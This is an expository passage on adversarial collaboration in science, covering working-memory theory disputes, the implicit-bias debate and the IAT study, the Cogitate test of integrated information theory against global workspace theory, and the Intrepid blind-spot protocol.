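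The theories disagree about whether remembering and thinking draw on the same limited supply of attention. Robert Logie in Edinburgh defended the multiple-component theory, in which separate specialised systems store and process information. A person should therefore be able to do sums while remembering letters with little loss of performance on either, as long as neither task is too hard on its own. Pierre Barrouillet and Valérie Camos in Switzerland defended time-based resource sharing, in which memories fade unless attention repeatedly refreshes them. People should therefore forget more letters when the sums take up more of the available time. Nelson Cowan in Missouri defended the embedded-processes theory, in which working memory is the currently active part of long-term memory. Attention can focus on only a few items at once, so letters and sums should compete for that focus.

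The first joint article, *Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory* by Doherty, Belletier and colleagues (2018), reports four experiments on whether memory and processing suffer when people do both at once. Later work added the effects of ageing. Before collecting data, the groups preregistered their predictions, methods and analysis plans, and two laboratories ran each study at the same time. This design is stronger than that of the Linda experiments, because a result that depended on one laboratory's students would probably not have appeared in the other.

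None of the groups gave up its theory. Cowan and colleagues say that such a collaboration will not usually persuade senior researchers to adopt a rival's view. They argue that it instead pushes researchers towards more similar versions of their theories, because all the theories must explain the same growing body of results. Readers also get findings that people with opposing interpretations accept as valid.

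A theory that changes to fit each new result may be improving, or its defenders may be protecting it from refutation. Three theories that all fit the same data are hard to tell apart with more experiments of the same sort. Logie (2023), in *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, suggests two reasons why the debate lasted so long. People use different strategies on the same task, so an average across participants may describe a mixture that no single theory was meant to explain. The theories may also have different goals and work at different levels of explanation. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, a review by defenders of that model, finds that most theories share the model's core features and differ largely in detail and emphasis. It still credits the collaboration with making researchers study each other's models closely enough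 to find the key differences.

If Logie is right, some of the disagreement was never about what would happen in an experiment. The collaborators could have found this out sooner by asking, for each part of a theory, which rival denied it.

### An offer on implicit bias

The researchers on income and on working memory respected each other's methods, but those who argued about unconscious racial prejudice often did not. Many used the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which times people as they sort words and faces with two keys. If someone is faster when Black faces share a key with unpleasant words than when they share one with pleasant words, researchers infer an implicit bias against Black people. Critics replied that such scores might reflect unfamiliarity, sympathy or awareness of social inequality, and might not predict behavior. The dispute mattered outside psychology because experts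 were citing this research in lawsuits against employers.

In *Unconscious Prejudice and Accountability Systems* (2009), two of the critics, Philip Tetlock and Gregory Mitchell, proposed an adversarial collaboration with four phases. The two sides would first acknowledge that they were prone to the ordinary biases of people defending a position. Outsiders would then audit the existing research to see whether it supported the claims based on it. Next, the sides would design experiments and state how likely each result was under each view. Finally, they would say how confident they needed to be before changing their policy advice.

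The third phase turns a promise to be open-minded into arithmetic. For two rival hypotheses,

odds after the result = odds before the result × Bayes factor.

Suppose a sceptic is 80% sure, or has odds of 4 to 1, that implicit bias predicts nothing important in real workplaces. She agrees to an experiment in which experienced managers choose whom to promote. The experiment varies how much they know about the candidates and how much pressure they face to justify their choices. She also agrees that implicit bias would be four times as likely to predict discrimination among well-informed managers who have to justify themselves if she is wrong. If the experiment finds this, her odds should fall to 4 × 1/4 = 1, or 50% confidence. A second such result should take them to 1/4, or 20%. But if she treats the first result as only twice as likely if she is wrong, her odds fall only to 2 to 1 and she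 remains 67% sure. Tetlock and Mitchell cite research suggesting that experts left to themselves make less than half the change they should.

The proposal did not lead to a joint study for more than a decade. Tetlock and Mitchell name two things on which the sides had no common ground, but they don't describe a negotiation that broke down over a particular clause.

The two sides of the implicit bias debate lacked a shared standard of evidence. Critics dismissed laboratory experiments as unlike real workplaces, while researchers who believed in implicit bias could dismiss a null result by saying the measure of behaviour was too crude to pick up subtle hostility. The sides also disagreed about what counted as prejudice. Some researchers included differences in how often people blink while talking to someone of another race, which critics thought absurd.

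The sides also lacked a shared standard of proof, meaning how sure one must be before acting. Tetlock and Mitchell give a formula for this:

threshold = cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed case).

Someone who thinks it three times worse to accuse an innocent employer than to miss a guilty one needs to be 3/(3 + 1) = 75% sure of discrimination before making an accusation, while someone with the opposite priorities needs to be only 25% sure. These two people could agree that the chance of discrimination is 50% and still recommend opposite policies. No experiment can remove that difference, but stating the thresholds in advance would at least stop people from quietly changing them when the results contradict their views.

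The proposal came from parties to the dispute, who wrote that any research programme that refused this kind of self-examination failed the classic tests for science and should not be admissible in court. Opponents might reasonably have seen this as a threat. The same volume carried a reply by defenders of the research, *The existence of implicit bias is beyond reasonable doubt* (Jost, Rudman and colleagues, 2009), whose subtitle calls it "a refutation of ideological and methodological objections".

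Tetlock and Mitchell had given their proposal about an even chance of success. They wrote that adversarial collaboration is "most feasible when least needed", because people who share methods and respect each other can settle their disputes anyway. They thought it might be impossible where camps trade insults and have political allies who treat any concession as weakness. They expected the greatest benefit in a "murky middle" between these extremes, where they placed the implicit-bias dispute.

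### The Penn project

Tetlock had recommended the method for years without taking part in a collaboration himself. In 2021 he met Cory Clark, a behavioural scientist who studied bias among researchers, and they set up the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania. By the summer of 2022 it was running ten studies with several dozen researchers from about 30 institutions, as Berger (2022) reports in *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off*.

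Clark argues that scientists who disagree typically go on contradicting each other for years, become enemies, and die convinced they were right. She thinks scholars should attempt a joint study whenever their results contradict someone else's. In her slides, *Why and How to Collaborate with Adversaries*, she concedes that such projects take longer and are more likely to derail. She recommends that everyone agree on a definition of the disagreement before discussing methods.

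Her central requirement, which she calls "conditions of falsifiability", is that everyone name a study that could come out either way and agree to "at least slightly modify" their view if the result goes against them. This is a weaker commitment than the 2009 bet, in which one experiment could take a sceptic from 80% to 50%. That probably makes it easier to recruit people, but it also allows them to go on defending nearly the same theory after an unfavourable result.

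One of the first projects tested whether people judge information by its quality or by whether they like its conclusion. People told strong information from weak equally well whether they disliked the conclusion or didn't care about it. But they also rated unwelcome information lower, whether it was strong or weak. Clark said that both sides were "a little bit right and a little bit wrong", and the team began designing a second study.

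"Teams of rivals" (2025), by Clark and three co-authors, is the latest defence of the method and draws on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing. Roughly, a result supports a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. Mayo (2025) welcomes the connection in *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations (i)*. A rival can make a test more severe because he expects the theory to fail in particular places. He is less useful for testing an assumption he shares, such as the plateau that Kahneman and Killingsworth had both accepted.

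Tetlock is more cautious than Clark about disputes with high political stakes. He told Berger that an ideal adversarial collaboration needs a powerful authority who can press the parties to be reasonable, whereas Clark has to rely on persuasion. He doesn't know how to proceed when one side worries more about false accusations and the other worries more about missed cases, because he considers this difference moral rather than scientific.

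### The implicit-bias study of 2026

One of the Penn project's studies tested whether implicit bias predicts discrimination, and this time the collaborators finished. In *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026), Axt, Connor and eleven colleagues, including Tetlock, Mitchell and Clark, tested 2,114 white Americans. They used several indirect measures of racial attitudes, direct questionnaires about those attitudes, and established laboratory tasks that measure discriminatory behaviour. They analysed the data in many defensible ways so the result would not depend on one side's preferred method.

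The indirect measures predicted behaviour, but only modestly. The questionnaires explained about 45% of the differences between people in discriminatory behaviour, and the indirect measures explained about a further 2.5%. A critic who had expected the indirect measures to predict nothing would have to concede something, and so would a believer who had thought that people's own answers reveal little about their prejudice.

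Axt and colleagues write that the results allow both optimistic and pessimistic interpretations. The fourth phase of the 2009 proposal was meant to prevent this by having each side say in advance how large an effect would change its position. The new study also left out settings where managers have to justify their decisions, which had mattered most in 2009, so the question most relevant to the lawsuits remains open. All the collaborators agree they should study such settings next.

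The article also drew criticism from outside the team. The Replication Index blog post *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) complains that the collaborators did not include an IAT critic trained in psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement. The team had combined four tests into one estimate of implicit attitudes, but two of them contributed little, so the estimate was based mainly on two versions of the IAT that use nearly the same procedure. People who are good at the sorting they require may do well on both for reasons unrelated to race, yet the team's model assumed that the tests had nothing in common except implicit attitudes.

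This assumption affects whether implicit attitudes appear separate from the ones people report. The published model put the correlation between the two at 0.41. Under a different assumption, Replication Index gets 0.74, and a model with only one kind of attitude also fits the data well once it allows for similarities between the tests. These alternatives also depend on modeling choices. Still, a critic with this background would probably have raised the problem before the team settled on its model. Critics of the IAT turned out to have quite different objections, and an agreement between adversaries covers only the objections that the participants think of.

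### How many finish, and how many change their minds

The survey by Isch and colleagues is the best evidence on how often participants revise their views, but it can't show what share of collaborations succeed. The researchers wrote to 87 people, and 29 replied. They searched for published studies, so teams that gave up before publishing would rarely have turned up.

Of the 29 people who answered, 27 would do another adversarial collaboration, though nine of them only under particular conditions. Most thought the work was better than their usual research, and nobody thought it was worse. Five complained that their opponents had not changed their minds enough. Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted a thorough defeat. An arbiter of several projects suggested that the results had not justified a complete change of mind, because both sides had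 usually exaggerated beforehand.

Participants recalled how their views had changed after they knew the result, and the survey did not measure their beliefs before and after. People may forget how confident they were, or describe a slightly weaker position as the one they had always held.

Selection bias is a more serious problem. The disputes that reach publication may be the easy ones, between people who already trust each other and suspect that both are partly right. If half of all collaborations collapse and nobody in those changes their mind, the third of participants who reported a shift would be only a sixth of everyone who started. Researchers who privately doubt their theory also have good reason never to start, so the weakest theories may go untested.

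Isch and colleagues acknowledge most of this and suggest remedies. If a theory's leading proponents refuse, organisers could recruit people who have worked with them and have less at stake. Journals could look for contradictory findings and assemble teams to study them, so that joint studies no longer depend on two researchers getting along. Journals could also accept a study based on its design, before anyone has collected data, which would protect researchers whose careful work produces an undramatic result. Isch and colleagues recommend the method only for selected, well-defined disagreements, and don't expect it to transform all of science.

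A stand-in can make sure the test treats the theory fairly, but the leading proponent has promised nothing and can still reject the result. Tetlock and Mitchell would answer that a refusal to take part is informative too, since it suggests the debate has become too political for evidence to settle. Whether it does depends on who made the offer and on what terms. A researcher may turn down a joint study because she fears losing or because her opponents wrote the rules, and an outsider often can't tell which.

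## The Cogitate study: integrated information theory against global neuronal workspace theory

In the Cogitate project, the leading proponents of two theories of consciousness themselves agreed to a joint test. Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France defended global neuronal workspace theory (workspace theory). Giulio Tononi of the University of Wisconsin, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch defended integrated information theory (IIT). Both theories try to explain why some brain activity comes with an experience, such as seeing a face, while other activity does not. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

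Consciousness research had many theories and few direct comparisons between them. Zimmer (2025) reports in the *New York Times* that a 2021 survey identified 29 theories. Researchers had mostly gathered evidence for each theory separately, and Ferrante and colleagues point out that the support a theory received often depended on the methods researchers chose.

### What each theory claims

According to workspace theory, many specialised circuits in the brain process information in parallel without the person being aware of it. Information becomes conscious when it enters a network of neurons with long connections, which amplifies it and broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. Other systems can then use it, for example to remember or report what the person saw.

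Dehaene calls the moment of entry "ignition". He describes one of the experiments behind the idea in a lecture, *L'ignition, une signature cérébrale de l'accès à la conscience* (2026). He and two colleagues flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds, then letters that could hide it, and varied the delay between the two. As the delay increased, the brain's early responses to the digit grew gradually, but a later response, at around 370 milliseconds, rose steeply at about the delay where people began to report seeing the digit.

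IIT starts from experience, as Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) explain in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, the project's published plan. Tononi and his colleagues hold that every experience exists for the person who has it, has a structure, is specific, forms a whole and has definite limits. They then ask what a physical system must be like to have matching properties. They answer that its parts must affect one another so thoroughly that dividing the system would always lose something. They measure this as integrated information, written φ (phi).

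Four neurons that form two unconnected pairs have no integrated information as a group, however active each pair is, because treating the pairs as separate systems loses nothing. If all four influence one another, any way of dividing them loses something, so their integrated information, φ, is above zero. According to IIT, an experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects within the network where φ is highest, rather than a message that one part of the brain broadcasts to the others.

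Each theory therefore has a core claim about what consciousness is, based on broadcasting or integrated information, and a proposal about where in the brain it happens. Dehaene emphasises the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, along with connected areas elsewhere. Tononi and his colleagues expect φ to be highest in a "hot zone" towards the back of the brain, because neurons there have dense, grid-like connections.

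Cogitate tested the two theories' proposals about the brain. Ferrante and colleagues considered the core claims too difficult to test directly, and nobody can currently calculate φ for a human brain. The team focused on the two regions where the theories differ most and left out areas that both consider important. They acknowledge that a theorist whose prediction fails could change the proposed location and keep the core claims.

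### How the project worked

The project's history is on its website, ARC-COGITATE, on a page with the same title as the article. A small group met in Seattle in March 2018 to plan the collaboration, which formally began in 2019 with funding from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts led a team of researchers without a stake in either theory. They had only just begun collecting data when the pandemic closed laboratories in 2020. The team announced its results in New York in June 2023. The article, which has 41 authors, then spent nearly two years in peer review, bringing the project's total length to seven years.

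The proponents helped derive the predictions and design the experiment. Before the team analysed the data, they also approved the criteria for failure and how each possible outcome would be interpreted. After that, they were supposed to take no part in data collection or analysis. The separation was not quite complete, since ARC-COGITATE lists Boly as a methodological adviser and as the head of the Wisconsin site, one of three that recorded from patients. Other people made the recordings there and ran the analyses.

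The team recruited 256 participants and used three methods, each in at least two laboratories. It scanned 120 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow and shows fairly precisely where the brain is active, but responds slowly. Another 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. MEG tracks activity by the millisecond but locates it less exactly. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients whose doctors had placed electrodes inside their skulls to monitor the disease. Electrodes record both the location and timing of activity precisely, but they cover only the places the doctors needed to monitor.

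For fMRI and MEG, the team used a third of the usable data to tune its analysis. It added the resulting methods to the preregistration and then applied them to the other two thirds, which came from 73 people for fMRI and 65 for MEG. There were too few electrode recordings to divide this way.

Participants watched a series of faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes. Each picture faced left, right or forward and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In some blocks, participants had to spot one particular face and one particular object, so the letters and shapes were irrelevant to the task. In other blocks, the targets were a letter and a shape instead. This let the team look for brain activity that occurred whether or not a picture mattered for the task. Participants spotted about 97% of the targets. In a separate experiment, a surprise memory test confirmed that people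 were conscious of the irrelevant pictures too.

All the pictures were easy to see. Many earlier experiments had used stimuli so faint or brief that people missed some of them, and had compared the brain's responses to seen and missed stimuli. Ferrante and colleagues chose clear pictures so that nobody could blame a missing brain response on a weak stimulus. But this left them without an unconscious condition for comparison, which became one of Dehaene's main objections.

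### Where the brain represents what a person sees

The first prediction concerned decoding. A program learns from some trials to distinguish, say, brain activity for faces from activity for objects, and then classifies the activity from other trials. If it does better than chance, the activity contains information about the picture.

Workspace theory predicts that the prefrontal cortex contains information about what a person consciously sees, whether or not it matters for a task. IIT predicts that this information is best decoded from the back of the brain and that adding prefrontal activity does not improve the decoding. For a theory to pass, researchers had to decode both a picture's category (such as face or object) and its orientation from the theory's own region. Decoding one pair of categories and the orientation of one kind of picture was enough.

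The table gives approximate accuracies from Ferrante and colleagues for telling faces from objects (chance is 50%) and for telling which way a face was turned (chance is 33%).

| Method | Category, back of brain | Category, prefrontal | Orientation, back of brain | Orientation, prefrontal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | over 95% | 70% | 95% | not detected |
| MEG | above chance | above chance | 75% | 35% |
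| fMRI | 75% | 60% | 45% | not detected |

Workspace theory met its condition for category but did not clearly meet it for orientation. The only positive result for orientation was 35% with MEG, and some of that signal may have leaked from areas further back in the brain. In the electrode data, Bayes factors favoured the absence of orientation information in the prefrontal cortex by between 5 to 1 and 9 to 1. IIT met its condition because adding prefrontal activity did not improve decoding. For category, the electrode data favoured no improvement by about 19,000 to 1.

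The decoding result is weaker evidence for IIT than it appears from the numbers. IIT's proponents had recorded the prediction as non-critical, because their theory concerns information as it exists for the brain itself, not what an outside observer can extract, so a failure would have counted little against it. The test of added prefrontal activity did not distinguish between the theories either, because in workspace theory the prefrontal cortex broadcasts information that other areas already hold and need not add any.

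### How long the activity lasts

The theories differ more sharply about a picture that stays in view. IIT identifies an experience with the state of a network, so activity at the back of the brain should last as long as the experience does. According to workspace theory, the prefrontal cortex becomes active only when the contents of consciousness need updating. It should ignite between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds after the picture appears, and again after a blank screen replaces it. In between, the brain can store the information without sustained activity, for example through temporary changes in the strength of connections between neurons.

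Under the preregistration, the results would count against IIT if the back of the brain did not show sustained activity and information that tracked how long the picture lasted, and against workspace theory if the prefrontal cortex did not respond briefly both when the picture appeared and when it disappeared. It was enough for a theory's predicted pattern to appear for one feature, such as category or identity. The team concentrated on pictures that were irrelevant to the task.

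The electrodes gave the clearest results. Of 655 in the prefrontal cortex, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted responses both when it appeared and when it disappeared. For every one of them, the Bayes factor favoured another pattern by more than 3 to 1. The method was able to detect the predicted pattern, since it did so in about ten electrodes in visual areas. In an exploratory analysis that was not preregistered, the team allowed responses at any time and found one prefrontal electrode that responded to both events, about 0.15 seconds after each, which is earlier than workspace theory predicted.

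IIT passed, but only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was visible. Of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces, 8 stayed active that long. Most responded briefly when the face appeared, as one might expect if the brain mainly registers changes.

Another preregistered analysis tested whether, at each moment, two pictures of the same kind produced more similar patterns of activity across many electrodes than two pictures of different kinds. At the back of the brain, the difference between faces and objects lasted as long as the picture, as IIT predicts. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, although the face was still on the screen. In the prefrontal cortex, the difference between faces and objects appeared briefly at the beginning and did not return at the end. The team found no information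 there about which particular face or object the person had seen. The MEG version of this analysis supported neither theory.

Under the agreed criteria, IIT could pass because it succeeded on category, even though it failed on orientation. Ferrante and colleagues call this approach lenient. Both theories would have failed under a stricter rule that required every feature to last.

### Whether distant areas synchronise

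The third prediction was critical for both theories, meaning that the absence of the pattern a theory predicted would count against that theory. When a person sees a face, IIT predicts that areas specialised for faces will stay synchronised with early visual areas, which process simple features such as edges, for as long as the face is visible. This synchronisation should occur in the gamma range, which consists of fast rhythms of brain activity. Workspace theory predicts brief synchronisation between the specialised areas and the prefrontal cortex, about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the face appears.

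The preregistered measure was pairwise phase consistency. On each trial, the team measured the difference in phase, θ, between the rhythms at two sites, meaning how far one was ahead of the other in its cycle. It then compared every pair of trials, j and k:

PPC = average of cos(θ_j − θ_k) over all pairs of trials.

If one site is always ahead of the other by the same amount, every difference is zero and the PPC is 1. If the amount varies at random from trial to trial, the PPC is close to 0.

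Neither theory's prediction about synchronisation held. With electrodes, the team found some synchronisation between the specialised areas and early visual areas, but it lasted less than 0.75 seconds and occurred only at low frequencies. Most of it came from both sites responding to the same picture. The team did not find the predicted synchronisation with the prefrontal cortex. The electrode data favoured "no effect" only weakly to moderately, with Bayes factors between about 1 and 5 across the two tests. MEG also showed only early synchronisation at low frequencies.

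Because the preregistered measure had found nothing, the team added a second one, which is less sensitive to noise and detects whether the strength of activity at two sites rises and falls together. With this measure, the specialised areas were connected to the prefrontal cortex in the gamma range at about the time workspace theory predicts. The connection with early visual areas was again brief, contrary to IIT. The prefrontal result is promising for workspace theory, but it needs confirmation in new data, because trying a second measure after the first has failed raises the chance of a false positive.

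Later accounts can easily leave out this difference. In its 2026 summary of Cogitate, the team that ran a related animal study counted the prefrontal connection as support for workspace theory but didn't mention that the analysis was exploratory.

The article's supplementary information (2025) lists eight departures from the preregistration, and half of them concern these connectivity analyses. Besides adding the new measure, the team pooled fMRI trials that it had planned to analyse separately and changed how it corrected for multiple tests. It also relaxed its rule of including only electrodes with sustained activity, because too few of those were in the right places. Outside the connectivity analyses, it kept three patients who performed slightly below the required standard, because it had recruited 34 patients instead of the intended 50. The list lets readers see which results depend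 on choices made after preregistration. The missing prefrontal response at the end of a picture does not depend on the changes to the connectivity analyses.

### Three readings of the same data

Cogitate's discussion is written in three voices, rather than the two Kahneman had recommended for a joint study, because the neutral team gave its own assessment before the two sides gave theirs. The team considered the lack of sustained synchronisation the most direct challenge to IIT, and the lack of ignition when the picture disappeared the most direct challenge to workspace theory. It did not announce a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

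Boly, Koch and Tononi wrote that the results supported their view that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness, with no need for the prefrontal cortex or global broadcasting. The experiment could not show that much, because the team only recorded brain activity and did not test whether people would still see the pictures without a working prefrontal cortex.

Proponents of integrated information theory attributed the missing synchronisation largely to the small number of electrodes in early visual areas, which had only 12, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also objected that the relaxed rule had included electrodes irrelevant to their prediction, and suggested that the synchronisation might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted.

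With only 12 electrodes, the team could easily have missed an effect. However, Ferrante and colleagues report that the stricter choice of electrodes gave similar results, and MEG, which covers the whole head, did not show sustained gamma synchronisation either. Boly, Koch and Tononi also object to the MEG analysis because they think its choice of signals mixed active and inactive areas. The suggestion about lower frequencies came after the result, so it is the kind of small extra assumption that Kahneman warned about, although a new experiment could still test it.

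In his part of the supplement, Dehaene stressed that the prefrontal cortex had ignited for about 200 milliseconds, even for pictures irrelevant to the task, and he thought this more important than the failures. In his view, electrodes may miss fine details such as orientation because the prefrontal cortex represents a picture through many intermingled neurons, and each electrode averages over tens of thousands of them. He also argued that sustained activity at the back of the brain is no special success for IIT. Any physiologist would have predicted it, since visual neurons can respond to pictures even under general anaesthesia, and workspace theory treats it as unconscious processing.

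He explained the missing ignition by saying that people may not have noticed the picture disappear. In his view, they probably became aware of each picture for a moment and then thought about something else, since its disappearance was of no use to them. He suggested making the disappearance more interesting, for instance by having the object go behind a screen.

Part of this defence was on record before the results came out. In the plan by Melloni and colleagues, workspace theory predicts ignition when a picture disappears only "if this offset is consciously detected". But the criterion for failure in the 2025 article has no such condition, and nobody measured whether participants noticed the pictures disappear. The neutral team replied that the change from a picture to a blank screen was a clear change in experience, which the workspace should have registered somehow.

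Everyone had relied on the auxiliary assumption that people stay conscious of a picture for as long as it is visible. The surprise memory test showed that people had been aware of the pictures at some point, but not for how long. Cogitate needed a check on that duration, just as the bookkeeper in the bakery example times the queue so that the sisters can't argue later about whether the wait got shorter.

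Another defence of workspace theory, *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, makes a similar case. Its summary counts as confirmed a prediction of ignition between 200 and 800 milliseconds after a picture appears, although the preregistered window was 300 to 500 milliseconds. It also argues that the theory's central predictions concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, which an experiment with only visible pictures could not test. This does limit what Cogitate can show, but Dehaene had accepted the experiment as a test of his theory knowing that all the pictures would be visible.

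Dehaene does not appear to have changed his mind about ignition. In his 2026 lecture, he still presents it as a key prediction of the theory and concludes that it is biologically real. He allows that it is not fully all-or-none, but he bases this on earlier experiments, and the slides don't mention Cogitate.

Koch made a more visible concession at the New York meeting in 2023, though not about IIT. In 1998 he had bet the philosopher David Chalmers that science would locate the seat of consciousness in the brain within 25 years, and at the meeting he gave Chalmers a bottle of Madeira for winning, as Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) recounts. The essay is by a participant in another such collaboration, who had not expected the proponents to change their minds but thinks other scientists might.

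### The pseudoscience letters

Researchers outside the collaboration soon criticized both the experiment and one of the theories involved. Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory of consciousness, reviewed the article for *Nature* in July 2023. According to Zimmer, he complained that the team had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction, and doubted that it had tested the theories meaningfully. He published his review online in August.

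The team chose the brain regions beforehand, in consultation with both sides, but the regions for the two theories partly overlapped. The inferior frontal sulcus, a groove in the frontal lobe, was among the prefrontal areas for workspace theory and also in an extended set of areas for IIT. The team excluded it from the prefrontal areas when testing whether prefrontal activity improved decoding.

In September 2023, Lau and other critics published an open letter with 124 signatories, who called themselves "IIT-Concerned". The letter described IIT as pseudoscience. They argued that if any system that integrates information is conscious, then even plants might be slightly conscious. They also objected that Cogitate had not tested the theory's fundamental claims, and said they had a duty to protect the public from misinformation.

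The letter started a fierce argument on social media. In March 2025 the critics set out their objections in more detail in *Nature Neuroscience*. Tononi and his colleagues replied in the same journal that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact" and that the new article was an attempt at damage control. The Nautilus essay described the charge of pseudoscience as unwarranted but also criticised IIT's defence.

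The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. The critics said the experiment had not tested what is distinctive about IIT. Dehaene made nearly the same point when he wrote that it had tested none of the theory's mathematics, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they tested proposals about the brain. The two sides disagree about whether a theory whose core is so hard to test deserves to be called scientific, a question that no result from Cogitate could have answered.

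The critics stood by their objections when the article appeared. One of them, the psychologist Joel Snyder, told Zimmer that other theories could have generated the same predictions. Lau said that the results did not seem to have affected the theories at all. The critics had never agreed to the test, so they had no obligation to accept its results. They had also objected to treating IIT as a serious contender, and a joint study that starts from both theories can't settle that objection.

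### The second experiment and the animal studies

The consortium planned from the beginning to run a second experiment, which would provide the unconscious comparison Dehaene asked for. A demanding task draws participants' attention away from some of the pictures, so they consciously see some and miss others that are just as strong physically. Zimmer describes a video game in which volunteers catch coloured discs and press a button if they notice a blurry face drifting past. This is presumably the second experiment, since it doesn't match the one in the *Nature* article.

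The second experiment can also test whether brain activity just before a picture appears affects the chance of seeing it. On workspace theory, a person may miss a picture because the workspace is occupied with something else, so high activity in prefrontal and parietal areas beforehand should make seeing it less likely. IIT predicts that a person is more likely to see a picture if the relevant areas at the back of the brain are already more excitable. ARC-COGITATE's timeline, which runs to May 2025, lists preregistrations for the fMRI and MEG parts of the experiment but no results.

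Cogitate was the first of five adversarial collaborations on consciousness set up by the Templeton World Charity Foundation. A separate collaboration will test the theories in macaques and mice. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) published the plan in February, before the experiments, as *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Koch and Tononi are among the authors again. Dehaene is not, but the workspace side includes his long-standing collaborator Lionel Naccache.

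Fine probes will record individual neurons, which addresses Dehaene's complaint about large electrodes. The researchers will also stimulate the prefrontal cortex electrically in macaques and use light to silence its neurons in mice. This will let them test whether the prefrontal cortex affects how other areas represent a picture or a sound, which Cogitate's recordings could not show. They will keep collecting data until the Bayes factor reaches at least 10, a stricter standard than the 3 that Cogitate often used.

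The predictions of workspace theory have changed since Cogitate, where the absence of ignition at the end of a picture was part of the criterion for failure. In a new protocol, Gibbons and colleagues say this ignition is not a direct prediction of the theory, because it depends on awareness, and they list it as only a weak commitment. In Cogitate, the theory also predicted that activity would fall to baseline after the first ignition while the information was stored silently. Gibbons and colleagues say the workspace actively maintains the information for as long as the animal is conscious of it. Proponents may reasonably revise a theory after a failed prediction, but the new protocol presents these as the theory's predictions without explaining why they differ from those in Cogitate.

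The most novel test could also end in a draw. In mice, workspace theory passes if silencing the prefrontal cortex makes it harder to decode what the animal saw or heard from the parietal cortex, further back. IIT passes if decoding from parietal and sensory areas remains better than chance. If accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, with chance at 50%, both theories would pass. The result would count for one theory and against the other only if decoding were nearly unaffected or fell close to chance.

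## How to score a result: the Intrepid project and the reach of a test

Cogitate's criteria determined whether a prediction had passed, but not how strongly a pass supported a theory or which part of the theory it supported. Intrepid, another of the five consciousness projects that the Templeton World Charity Foundation set up, plans to quantify the evidence for each theory.

Intrepid tests three rival theories. Giulio Tononi again defends IIT. Karl Friston of University College London and Cyriel Pennartz of the University of Amsterdam defend two versions of predictive processing, the idea that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will deliver and corrects its errors. In Friston's version, active inference, what a person is conscious of changes only when the brain acts to reduce its uncertainty, for instance by moving the eyes or shifting attention. In Pennartz's version, neurorepresentationalism,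 the brain combines several senses into a layered model of the world, and experience arises at the model's highest level. Pennartz's theory holds that movement and attention can help, but that people can be conscious without them.

The three proponents and their colleagues agreed on three main experiments. In one, described in *Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics*, researchers use light to silence nearly inactive neurons in the visual cortex of mice. IIT predicts that this will change what the mice perceive, because a quiet neuron that could still fire is part of the network's structure of causes and effects, and silencing removes it. Another tests whether people become aware of a hidden picture sooner when they move their eyes towards it. The third concerns the experience of space around gaps in vision.

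The proponents are closer to the laboratory work than they were in Cogitate, where a neutral team led the project. According to the University of Amsterdam's *INTREPID* page, Pennartz's own group runs the mouse experiment, and Melanie Boly, who defended IIT in Cogitate, leads part of the work on space at Tononi's university. A second laboratory repeats each experiment, and a committee checks the analyses. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness* (2025) reports that the theorists may not change their predictions once an experiment has started.

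### Distances across the blind spot

Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina. When someone looks with one eye, the matching patch of visual cortex gets no direct input from that eye, yet the person sees no hole. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether the space there feels smaller than it is.

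In their main task, a participant wears red and green glasses so that only one eye sees the dots. Two pairs of dots appear, one after the other, and the participant reports which pair was closer together. One pair stays a fixed distance apart, and its dots may lie on opposite sides of the blind spot. If the participant picks that pair, the computer moves the dots of the other pair half a degree closer together for the next trial. Otherwise, it moves them half a degree farther apart. The adjusted pair's distance soon hovers around the point where the two pairs look equally far apart. If dots 12 degrees apart across the blind spot looked as far apart as dots 11 degrees apart elsewhere, the perceived space across the blind spot would have shrunk by one degree.

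The team calls such a shift "bias". It also measures precision, meaning how consistently people judge. It compares both measures with results from the other eye, which has no blind spot there. An eye tracker stops the trial if the participant looks away. In two further tasks, people match the size of a circle around the blind spot and judge the curve of a moving dot's path beside it. Laboratories in Glasgow and Toronto plan to test 32 people on each task.

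IIT predicts with medium confidence that the space will seem smaller, because less visual cortex corresponds to it. Active inference predicts, also with medium confidence, no bias but less consistent judgements, because the brain has less information. Neurorepresentationalism predicts with high confidence that there will be either no bias or a modest shrinkage, though high confidence is easier to reach when a prediction allows two outcomes.

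A small shrinkage would therefore fit both IIT and neurorepresentationalism. Abbatecola and colleagues acknowledge that the theories predicted a direction but not a size. They define a "modest" effect as one that is modestly significant in a standard statistical test. But significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect, so the same shrinkage could count as modest with 32 people and more than modest with 320.

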